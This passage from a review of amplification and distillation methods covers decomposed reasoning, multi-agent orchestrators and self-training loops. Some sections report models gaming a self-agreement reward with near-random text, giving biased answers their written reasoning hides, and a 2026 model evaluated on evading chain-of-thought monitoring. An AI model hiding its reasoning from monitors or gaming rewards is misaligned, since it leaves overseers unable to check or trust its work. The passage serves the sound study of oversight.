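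Raters also had less freedom than an overseer should have. Wu and colleagues wanted them to treat the lower-level summaries as assistance and consult the book when something seemed wrong, which might have corrected the error that turned a dance into a marriage proposal. The researchers gave this up because their models could read so little at once and because it would have complicated the software and the raters' job.

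### Finding the step that failed

A tree of summaries is useful even when its final output is poor, because someone can trace a false statement back to the passage where it began. Ought based a way of working on this idea, as part of its case for what it now called process supervision, which means supervising the steps of reasoning and not only the result. Its researchers argued that a long-range forecast, for example, is only as good as its assumptions and reasoning.

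In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe how a developer can improve such a system by hand. The developer writes a short chain of model calls and runs it on examples with known answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer checks a record of every call to find the one that failed, then rewrites that step or splits it further. Reppert and colleagues tried this on questions about scientific papers for Elicit, Ought's research assistant. Elicit's existing method picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it. The table compares that method with the best version they developed, on papers held back for testing.

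| Question about a paper | Number tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions from readers of language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

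Some of these tests are small. The rise from 25 to 65 per cent is a rise from 5 to 13 placebos correctly described, out of 20. The last row is encouraging because the researchers developed the method on medical trials and then applied it to a different field.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from reasoning in steps. On the first question, the old method missed the placebo in 14 trials, and each time it had failed to find the paragraph that mentioned the placebo most clearly. The researchers added two procedures. One followed the steps they would have taken themselves, listing the groups in the trial, describing each, and asking whether any received a placebo. The other asked the model about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. The researchers inspected the records and found that the second procedure accounted for almost all of the improvement. A simple search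 for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 per cent, but it was very poor at describing what the placebo was.

Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that their decompositions mostly helped the model use long documents better. The models they used were seriously weak at this, and the gain may be smaller with models that can read a whole paper at once. Worked examples also accounted for part of the improvement. On the question about sticking to the treatment, choosing paragraphs better raised accuracy from 53 to 61 per cent, and showing the model examples of good answers raised it to 70. Without those examples, adding a step to reconsider the chosen paragraphs lowered accuracy from 61 to 54 per cent.

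The developers also always had the correct answers, so they knew when to look for a fault. An IDA overseer working on a question nobody can answer would first have to notice that there was a fault, and inspecting the steps may not reveal it. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which a model that had answered all of a question's subquestions correctly still got the full question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Having the model write out its reasoning lowered that rate.

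Process supervision also takes more human effort. In another 2022 study, Uesato and colleagues compared it with feedback on results alone, using mathematical word problems. Feedback on the steps made the steps more correct but needed more labels from people. Reppert and colleagues expected that without much better tools, training on outcomes would eventually outperform process supervision by a wide margin. They hoped models would take over most of the splitting and checking, and that distillation would make long chains of calls cheaper.

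### Whether the model uses the steps it writes

Checking a model's steps is of little use if they are unrelated to its answer. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Earlier tests had given them reason to doubt that models' reasoning was faithful. Models gave socially biased answers and justified them without mentioning the bias, and they often kept the same answer after researchers cut their reasoning short or added mistakes to it.

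Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question helps. They used one of Anthropic's models, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model reasoned about each question in three ways:

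- **Chain of thought:** the model thinks step by step in ordinary prose and then answers.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** the model writes subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answers them one after another in the same call.
- **Factored decomposition:** the model writes the subquestions, and separate calls answer them without seeing the original question. The model can then revise the remaining subquestions in light of the replies. A last call gets the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an option.

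The researchers could not directly observe the model's real reasoning, so they tested the faithfulness of its written reasoning by altering it. They cut the written reasoning off at various points and checked how soon the model settled on its final answer. They also planted a mistake in one step, let the model continue, and counted how often the answer changed. In both tests, a model that relies on its written steps should be affected more than one that doesn't.

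The other two tests added something that should not affect the answer. In one, the user said they thought a particular wrong answer was correct. In the other, the correct option in every worked example was A. The model never mentioned these influences in the reasoning the researchers checked, so a drop in accuracy meant that something missing from the written reasoning had affected its answers.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
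|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy after the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy when every example's answer is A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

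Factored decomposition produced the most faithful reasoning on these measures, but it was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought, a difference of about 50 of the 1,200 questions. It was still 2.1 points more accurate than showing the model some examples and having it answer immediately. That gain came mainly from the two collections whose questions need several steps. On elementary science questions, answering immediately was more accurate, at 88.0 per cent against 85.7.

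The most informative test for IDA is the one in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Chain-of-thought decomposition suffered most even though it also used subquestions, presumably because the suggestion was still in the model's context as it answered each one. Answering the subquestions in separate calls, as IDA does, seems to protect the answers. The protection was incomplete, probably because the suggestion was still included in the calls that wrote the subquestions and chose the final option.

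Answering subquestions separately caused some failures. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no answer, and then repeated it. In the planted-mistake test, a model that changes its answer in a third of cases is using its steps. This is good for anyone checking them, but a real mistake in a step would lead the model to a wrong answer just as easily. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to answer by decomposition might improve both accuracy and faithfulness, but left this for later work.

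### When less of the reasoning is on the page

Models have become far more capable since 2023, and developers now rely on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Gizmodo reports that in 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues co-signed a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's model card showed that Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

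OpenAI qualified these findings, which came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Astra uses a "looped" design, in which the network can run the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts were more worried about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take this design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

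Answering subquestions in separate calls might avoid some of this weakness. The calls can share information only as text, so a monitor can read everything that one contributes to the next. Reppert and colleagues make the related point that if one call writes out some reasoning and another has to solve the task from that alone, the reasoning must have played a part in the answer. If someone told the system to evade monitoring, a call answering a subquestion wouldn't receive that instruction unless the subquestion included it, and the monitor could see it there.

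But if a model acquired a habit of concealment in training, every copy would have it without being instructed. The final call in factored decomposition also receives the whole question, so a strong enough model could silently work out its own answer and ignore the subanswers. If OpenAI is right that the risk lies mostly in tasks that need little reasoning, splitting a hard question into easy ones would also create more of the tasks that are hardest to monitor, although each would matter less.

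Answering separately also doesn't make the copies' mistakes independent. Shi and colleagues measured how closely different judges' errors matched, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The result was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Copies of one model probably share even more mistakes than models from two companies do, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

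Distillation creates a further difficulty for IDA because the distilled model answers without writing out its steps, as in the 2018 puzzles. The overseer could ask for the steps again and compare the results, but a model that can answer directly may no longer need the steps it writes.

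## Are advanced systems being built from cooperating sub-agents?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues split questions among separate model calls to make a model's reasoning easier to trust, but developers now split tasks this way mostly to get more work done. An early example was AutoGPT, an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023. Belcic explains in *What is AutoGPT?* that the program splits a user's goal into smaller tasks and has GPT-4 and other OpenAI models do them. By mid-April, Fortune (2023) was describing AutoGPT as a category of software that could plan and run a campaign to gain Twitter followers.

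That same month, people who follow alignment research discussed whether this progress was a reason to return to IDA. One argument for returning was that programs like AutoGPT might offer new ways to test the method. Another was that if future systems were going to hand tasks to sub-agents anyway, a safety method with the same structure would suit them. The main objection was that AutoGPT showed that GPT-4 could do many tasks, but not whether people could oversee such a system. The person who raised it agreed that AutoGPT might make an IDA experiment possible, but only with a measure of alignment that researchers could track as capability rose, and knew of no good one. A failed experiment would also leave a system that was more capable and less aligned.

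The objection is sound, but it doesn't count against Christiano's hope that developers would want teams of copies anyway. Whether they do is a question about capability, and there is much more evidence on it now than in 2023.

### What an orchestrator does

Most of these systems have an *orchestrator*, a model that divides a task among other model instances and combines their results. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an "agent swarm" as a system in which the orchestrator creates sub-agents while it works, gives them different instructions, tools or underlying models, and runs several at once. In OpenAI's book experiment, by contrast, a program fixed every split before the model started reading.

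Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such product. When a user asks a research question, a lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the system cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens and the plan might otherwise be lost. It then starts several sub-agents, usually three to five at a time, which search the web separately and report their findings. The lead agent decides whether it needs more research and writes the answer once it has enough. Another agent adds the citations.

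Most of this has a counterpart in the 2018 algorithm:

| Step | Anthropic's research system | IDA |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The lead agent plans the research | The overseer, or a network imitating the overseer, chooses subquestions |
| Delegating | Each sub-agent gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and the limits of its task | Each copy of the model gets a subquestion |
| Working | Sub-agents search, each in its own context | Copies answer separately |
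| Combining | The lead agent writes the report | The overseer gives the final answer |
| Learning | None | A new model trains to give that answer directly |

The sub-agents' work depends heavily on the lead agent's instructions. At first, Anthropic let the lead agent give short ones, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, so Anthropic added rules to the lead agent's prompt: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

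### What these systems leave out

A person asks the question at the start of this process and reads the report at the end. In between, a model decides what the question involves and how much each finding matters. In IDA, the overseer is supposed to make those decisions.

Some human guidance enters through the prompts. Anthropic's engineers studied how skilled people do research and wrote those strategies into the instructions. Human testers also noticed that the agents kept choosing web pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. Comparing the sub-agents' results would probably not have revealed this, since they all had the same preference. But giving a system advice on how to search is very different from having an overseer whose way of splitting up tasks defines what the system is trying to do.

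These products also have no distillation step, so finishing one report does not make the system better at the next, and it needs the sub-agents again. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, does train its orchestrator, using reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other developer that had publicly disclosed doing this among the industrial systems it examined. According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, the training rewards the quality of the overall solution and the completion of subtasks by sub-agents, which discourages the orchestrator from starting sub-agents that do nothing useful.

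Moonshot trains its orchestrator to divide work better, and the orchestrator still divides work after training, whereas IDA trains a distilled model to answer directly.

### Gains on broad searches

Anthropic compared a single Claude Opus 4 agent with a team in which Opus 4 led Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents. The team did 90.2 per cent better on Anthropic's internal research questions. One task was to find every board member of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its sub-agents and found the answer, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

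That result is weak evidence that teamwork itself helped. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and that multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic itself attributes most of the benefit of using several agents to the extra tokens they can devote to a task. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

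The choice of baseline also matters in Moonshot AI's results. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), introduced a swarm that can run up to 100 sub-agents, according to *Orchestration Traces*. On BrowseComp, the model card lists scores of 78.4 per cent for the swarm, 60.6 for a single agent, and 74.9 for a single agent with context management, which keeps a long search from filling the model's context window. The swarm leads the plain agent by 17.8 points but the context-managed agent by only 3.5. On WideSearch, a test of broad searches, the swarm scored 79.0 and the single agent 72.7, with no context-managed score for comparison.

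Speed is a more certain benefit. The announcement of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* reports that the swarm cut running time by 80 per cent in internal tests and needed between a third and less than a quarter of the "critical steps" on broad searches. This measure counts only the steps in the longest branch of the work, so five sub-agents taking ten steps each at the same time count as ten steps, though the developer pays for fifty. Anthropic also cut research time by up to 90 per cent by running sub-agents and their tools in parallel.

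Customers dislike waiting, so developers could adopt sub-agents just because running them in parallel is faster. In IDA, though, the next model learns no more from an answer produced in two minutes than from the same answer produced in ten, so the copies can run one after another. Companies selling a research assistant would rather avoid that delay.

### Splitting a long text

A better test of splitting tasks compares two versions of the same system, one that can call further copies of a model and one that can't. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) made this comparison on texts too long or too dense for a model to handle well in one reading.

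This method keeps the full text in a programming environment and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, split it up and call a model on the pieces. The code can make these calls in a loop, so a few lines of code can start a separate call for every line of a long document. The environment stores the replies, and the model keeps working until it marks an answer as final.

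The table shows GPT-5's scores out of 100 and the average cost per attempt. GPT-5 used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls.

| | Questions about a code collection | Research across 1,000 documents | Counting by category (OOLONG) | Comparing all pairs (OOLONG-Pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 reading the text directly | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
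| With code but no sub-calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| With sub-calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| With sub-calls up to three levels deep | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from letting the model search the text with code. Adding sub-calls made little difference. OpenCode, a coding agent that could open the documents as a file, did slightly better than the one-level version on both tasks. These questions depend on a few passages, so once the model has found them, there is little work left to divide among sub-calls.

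Sub-calls mattered on the last two tasks, where almost every line bears on the answer. Counting questions by category requires reading each question and deciding what kind it is. The version without sub-calls resorted to keyword searches and did worse than GPT-5 reading the text directly. On the task with pairs, sub-calls raised the score while lowering the cost, so a larger budget can't explain that gain. That task's 32,000 tokens also fit easily in GPT-5's 272,000-token context window, yet GPT-5 got almost nothing right when it read them in one go.

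The pattern was weaker with Qwen3-Coder, an open model. On questions about code, the version without sub-calls scored 66.0, and the score fell with each added level of sub-calls, to 44.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues found that this model often made syntax errors in its code, and that deeper levels spread these errors to more calls.

The study also bears on who should choose how to split a problem. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems with interdependent parts. It solved 38.7 per cent working alone and 50.6 per cent with sub-calls. Chess and logic scores rose sharply with sub-calls, but mathematics fell from 26.0 to 5.6 per cent and computer science from 40.4 to 11.0. When the researchers added hints about how to break up the problems, mathematics rose to 32.0, computer science to 46.0 and the overall score to 65.6. In mathematics and computer science, the same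 model with the same tools went from doing much worse than it did alone to doing somewhat better, because people had told it how to split the problems. IDA relies on this kind of human contribution, though here the researchers could check the results and improve their hints.

### Who should be in charge

Christiano and colleagues expected splitting a task to be easier than doing it, but developers seem to find coordination quite demanding. Anthropic used its stronger model to direct weaker ones, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, partly to save money.

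*SwarmResearch* (2026), which uses teams of coding agents to search for better solutions to open-ended problems, provides a cleaner example. In one experiment, the orchestrator only chose which earlier solution the next sub-agent should build on, without writing instructions or contributing ideas. MiniMax-M2.5, the model that did the coding, "struggled" even with this reduced role, so the researchers gave the role to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Choosing among half-finished solutions may be harder than splitting a question, and one model's difficulty doesn't refute the general argument. But in IDA a trained imitation of the overseer does nearly all the coordinating, and that may not be the easy part to learn.

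*SwarmResearch* also reports that its full system beat CORAL, another multi-agent system, on 10 of 15 tasks and tied on 2, with each system given $50 per task. The equal budgets make the comparison fairer, but it can't show that a team beats a single agent because both systems are teams.

### A million steps without a mistake

The most striking success for splitting tasks is on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

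Their system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with twenty disks. Each model call received only the information it needed for one move and made that move. Several calls attempted each move separately, and the system accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. It also threw out replies with signs of trouble, such as the wrong format, on the theory that a reply in the wrong format probably has the wrong move too.

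Suppose each call picks the right move with probability *p* and otherwise picks one particular wrong move. The vote then picks the right one with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If each model call is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of making 100 moves in a row without a mistake is only about 37 per cent. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of an error on any move falls to about one in a million, and the chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake is about one in three. Requiring a lead of four raises that to about 99 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models were good enough.

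This answers one of the worries raised by the book summaries, where mistakes accumulated from level to level. A long chain of steps can be reliable if the system corrects errors at each step. But voting corrects errors only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. When most of the copies make the same mistake, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen. For example, if a model picks the right move 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy to 23 per cent.

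The Towers of Hanoi puzzle also suits this method unusually well. Researchers defined the steps in advance, and the position of the disks contains all the information the next call needs. Two calls that agree produce the same move, so the system can count votes by checking for an exact match. That check wouldn't work for paragraphs about a transit system, because two good ones would almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether answers are equivalent, but that judgement could also be wrong.

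Isolating each step has its own drawback. *LEAD* (2026), which tries it on Hanoi and on a puzzle about swapping coloured pieces, notes that discarding the history keeps old mistakes from building up in the context. But discarding the history also removes the record a model would need to find its mistakes, and the paper's full title refers to a "no-recovery bottleneck" in long chains of reasoning.

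### One agent and many on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested single agents and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every system had the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of rounds, so a single agent could work for more rounds than each member of a team.

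The table gives average success rates in per cent for a single agent and two of the teams. In one team, an orchestrator directs the sub-agents and checks their work, while in the other, agents work separately and the system simply joins their outputs. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Tasks | One agent | Orchestrator and sub-agents | Separate agents |
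|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Finding information across web pages | 31.8 | about 32 | about 21 |
| Common office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | about 56 |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
| Work on a computer's command line | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 17.0 |

Financial analysis divides well into separate subtasks. One sub-agent read news about regulation, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to follow these lines of research one after another and didn't get far enough with any of them.

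In Minecraft, each action depends on the one before. A single agent crafted a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and making the wall. In a team with the same task, the orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took an instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team used up its budget on messages that the task hardly needed.

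Hanoi is also sequential, so order alone isn't the obstacle. The difficulty seems to depend on how much information each step needs about the others, and whether it fits in a short message. A Hanoi position fits on one line. In Minecraft, the agents had to track a changing situation and several constraints at once, and Kim and colleagues think this left little capacity for communicating about them.

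Working together lowered performance by an average of 0.3 per cent across all tasks and teams. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks, because there is less left to gain and the agents still have to spend effort on coordination. But on the office tasks, agents that discussed the work among themselves scored 66.4, somewhat better than the single agent's 62.9. Each of the two sets of computing tasks had only 20 problems, too few for differences of a point or two to mean much.

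The 17-fold error amplification that Kim and colleagues report for separate agents is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed at tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Teams and single agents had equal numbers of rounds, but teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens, even though the paper also describes the token budgets as matched. Teams did worse in Minecraft despite using more tokens, so that result is more convincing than their gains in finance, which the extra tokens may partly explain.

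On some work that divides well, teams of agents still outperform single agents given the same number of rounds, but nobody has shown as clearly that they do so given the same number of tokens. The theoretical paper *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives two reasons to expect losses from using teams on a fixed budget. Agents' reports fill up the context window, and agents that share the same weaknesses can amplify each other's errors. Kim and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues in which the benefits of teams shrank as the underlying models improved. The strongest models Kim and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer near the frontier, so the comparison may now favour single agents more on tasks like these.

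### Why training can tolerate waste

A team of agents that uses fifteen times the tokens is only worth selling if its results justify the expense. The requirement for training is weaker, because the collaboration, as Christiano and colleagues put it, "just needs to help *at all*". Anthropic says its team works mainly by using more tokens. This weakens the case for teamwork itself, but it isn't a problem for IDA, because the amplified system is supposed to use more tokens than the model it trains.

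However, the extra spending is only worthwhile if the team's answers are better. Christiano and colleagues also argued that a copy of the model that sees the answers to subquestions will outperform one that doesn't. But in the Minecraft tests the orchestrator's success rate was half that of an agent with no help, and GPT-5.2 got much worse at mathematics when it split problems without hints. Subanswers can distract the model or use up effort that would have gone into the problem itself. Training the next model on the results of these tests would have taught it to do worse.

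An overseer could avoid much of this by splitting only some questions. Anthropic, for example, instructs its lead agent to use one agent for simple facts. The overseer then has to know which questions are worth splitting. Kim and colleagues could see that Minecraft was a bad case for splitting because the game showed whether the agents had succeeded. Without such a check, the overseer would have to judge from the question alone, and a long report from ten sub-agents can look more thorough than a short answer from one.

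Comparisons at equal budgets also matter for training, because if one model thinking for longer gives better answers than a team with the same budget, a developer will train on the longer thinking. That would still be amplification in a broad sense, but a person would have no subquestions to choose.

### If single models win

Single models could come to outperform teams on most tasks if developers find ways for them to use very long contexts reliably. Zhang and colleagues expect contexts to keep growing, and Moonshot's single agent got most of the swarm's advantage on BrowseComp just by managing its context well. The poor scores on OOLONG-Pairs suggest a bigger window wouldn't be enough by itself, because GPT-5 failed on a text that filled only about an eighth of its window.

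Such an outcome would weaken the argument that developers will build the structure of IDA anyway. They would have to pay to split tasks among agents for the sake of safety, while competitors skipped that step. More of the work would also happen inside a single model, without the messages between agents that people can read.

Splitting work among sub-agents might still be worth the expense as a way of checking, because an overseer can't read the ten million tokens that a model might take in at once. One model could do the whole task while sub-agents examined parts of the result and reported to a person. IDA would then be a method for judging work, much like recursive reward modelling. Developers would have less reason to pay for it, because checking would make a product more expensive without making it more capable.

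## Can a model improve by learning from its own amplified answers?

The experiments with people, split questions and sub-agents mostly tested amplification alone. IDA also needs the whole cycle of amplification and distillation to keep working for many rounds, on tasks where nothing outside the cycle can check the answers.

Researchers have run many such training loops, and the results depend heavily on whether the loop has an *external reward*, a score from outside the loop such as a game result, a passed test or a checked proof. Loops with one have produced some of the most capable AI systems. Loops without one often break down, though some have taught small models to add numbers far longer than any in the examples they were given.

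### When something outside the loop keeps score

AlphaZero improved by imitating its own search, but the rules of the game determined who had won. Zhang and Parkes (2023) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* that it also needed a perfect simulator of the game to search. Its successor, MuZero, learned a model of the game but still needed the real game throughout training to keep that model accurate.

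Developers now use a similar check to train language models to reason. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, writing out its reasoning, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) credits this method with the performance of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 on mathematics, coding and science. Their performance shows that models can learn a great deal from their own long reasoning when a program filters the results.

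In *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), a model writes easier versions of a problem, then easier versions of those, and practises on them all. Simonds and Yoshiyama call this recursive problem decomposition, but unlike in IDA, the model never combines the answers to small problems into the answer to a large one. The problems are integrals, and a program checks every answer. It picks five random points, computes the integral numerically over a short interval around each, and accepts the model's formula if it agrees to within 1 per cent.

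With this check, a small Llama model's score on 100 test problems rose from 1 to 82 per cent after it practised on about 500 variants of each of ten training problems. Training on the ten problems alone never raised its score above 3 per cent. A larger model rose from 50 to 73 per cent on the 2025 qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee, a student competition. It reached 90 per cent after extra practice on variants of each question it had failed, though the researchers counted a question as solved if the model got it right at any point during that practice.

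The check also protected the loop from bad variants. One of the paper's examples starts with the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), which simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), a standard textbook case. The first "easier" variant, x²/(x⁴ + 1), is much harder, and the next, 1/(x² + 1), is the original problem. Bad variants like these did little damage because the model earned no reward for problems it couldn't solve. By contrast, if an IDA overseer splits a question badly, the resulting wrong answer goes into the training data.

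Even a good check can have gaps. In early runs, some models got credit for trivial answers, such as the integral sign itself, so the researchers added filters. But this kind of check does not get worse as the model gets better, a point He and colleagues make about compilers and proof checkers.

### Addition learned from the model's own working

Zhang and Parkes built one of the closest imitations of the IDA loop in a language model. They first taught a model with 582 million parameters two ways to add numbers of up to six digits: a fast way, which gives the answer at once, and a slow way, which adds the last digits and leaves a smaller problem. For 141 + 123, the slow way gives a last digit of 4 and leaves 14 + 12.

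After that, the model produced all its own training answers. To add two longer numbers, it simplified the problem one digit at a time, guessed the rest after each step, and took the most common of five guesses. It then solved the same sum with the two numbers swapped, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answers differed. The slow working and the vote were the amplification. For the distillation, the researchers trained the next version to give the surviving answers directly. No overseer took part, because a program ran the procedure and the original lessons had fixed how to split a sum.

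The loop ran for 22 rounds and ended when the model did not learn 29-digit sums well enough to continue. The final model still got between 98 and 100 per cent of test sums right at every length up to 29 digits. Its accuracy was 88 per cent at 30 digits, 52 per cent at 32, and zero from 35 digits on. A smaller model, taught sums of up to eight digits, reached 24 digits.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler loop on more tasks. The loop relied on the fact that a model trained on sums of one length can often do slightly longer ones. Each round, the model answered problems a little harder than those it had trained on, then trained on its own answers. For the harder tasks, the researchers also filtered these answers without checking them against correct ones.

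| Task | Taught with correct answers | Self-training | Result | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (Zhang and Parkes) | Up to 6 digits | 22 rounds, with voting and swapped sums | 98–100% up to 29 digits | Failed to continue at 29 digits |
| Addition with digits reversed (Lee and colleagues) | Up to 16 digits | Roughly 80 rounds, no filter | Nearly perfect up to 100 digits | No limit in sight |
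| Copying a string of digits | Up to 10 digits | About 100 rounds, no filter | Perfect beyond 120 digits | No limit in sight |
| Addition in the usual order | Up to 10 digits | 60 rounds, dropping short answers | Over 98% up to 70 digits | Collapsed within 10 rounds without the filter |
| Multiplication with written steps | Up to 5 × 5 digits | 31 rounds, voting and dropping short answers | Nearly perfect up to 9 × 9 digits | 13.7% on 6 × 6 digits after 7 rounds without filters |
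| Shortest path through a maze | Up to 9 moves | About 20 rounds, with voting | Paths of up to 30 moves | Collapsed without voting |

These results show that a loop without an external reward can improve a model substantially, but the tasks are unusually favourable. Each has a simple rule that stays the same however long the problem gets, so a model that has learned the rule for 20 digits has very little more to learn for 21. The researchers could also increase the difficulty in small, known steps, whereas nobody can measure so precisely how much harder one transit comparison is than another. Lee and colleagues also kept millions of correct starting examples in the training mix throughout.

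The filters worked because wrong answers tended to be too short and different models made different mistakes. Five multiplication models, trained from different random starting points, averaged 31 per cent accuracy when multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit one. Of the answers on which at least four of the five agreed, 93.3 per cent were right. On mazes, voting did about as well as a program that checked the path.

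A mistake that got past the filters tended to stay. The models became less accurate on examples they had got wrong, because they had trained on the wrong answers. They could still improve on other problems, especially if the errors were scattered. When the researchers planted mistakes, random numbers did less harm than answers with a digit dropped or slightly changed, which resembled the models' own errors. This agrees with Möhn's small experiment, in which a model averaged out its overseer's random errors.

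### When agreement is the only reward

The arithmetic models learned by imitation, but researchers have also tried reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every attempt that reached the most common answer. At its peak, the model did about twice as well on new problems as it had before training. On two of three training sets, it essentially matched a model trained on the correct answers.

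On the third set, of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept helping. The reward for agreement kept rising because the model had learned to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. When all 32 attempts agree, they all earn the full reward. Stopping early would have avoided the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires some problems with known answers.

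He and colleagues tested five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence, and all five showed the same rise and fall. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps. Their explanation is that such rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. If the most common answer has probability *p*, an idealised round of training changes it to

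*p*′ = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

where *k* is greater than 1 and depends on how far training lets the model move. Suppose *k* is 3, and that a model gives a certain wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and the right one 35 per cent. After one round the wrong answer has risen to 67 per cent and the right one has fallen to 19. After two rounds they are at 86 and 8 per cent. Real training moves in smaller steps, but in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

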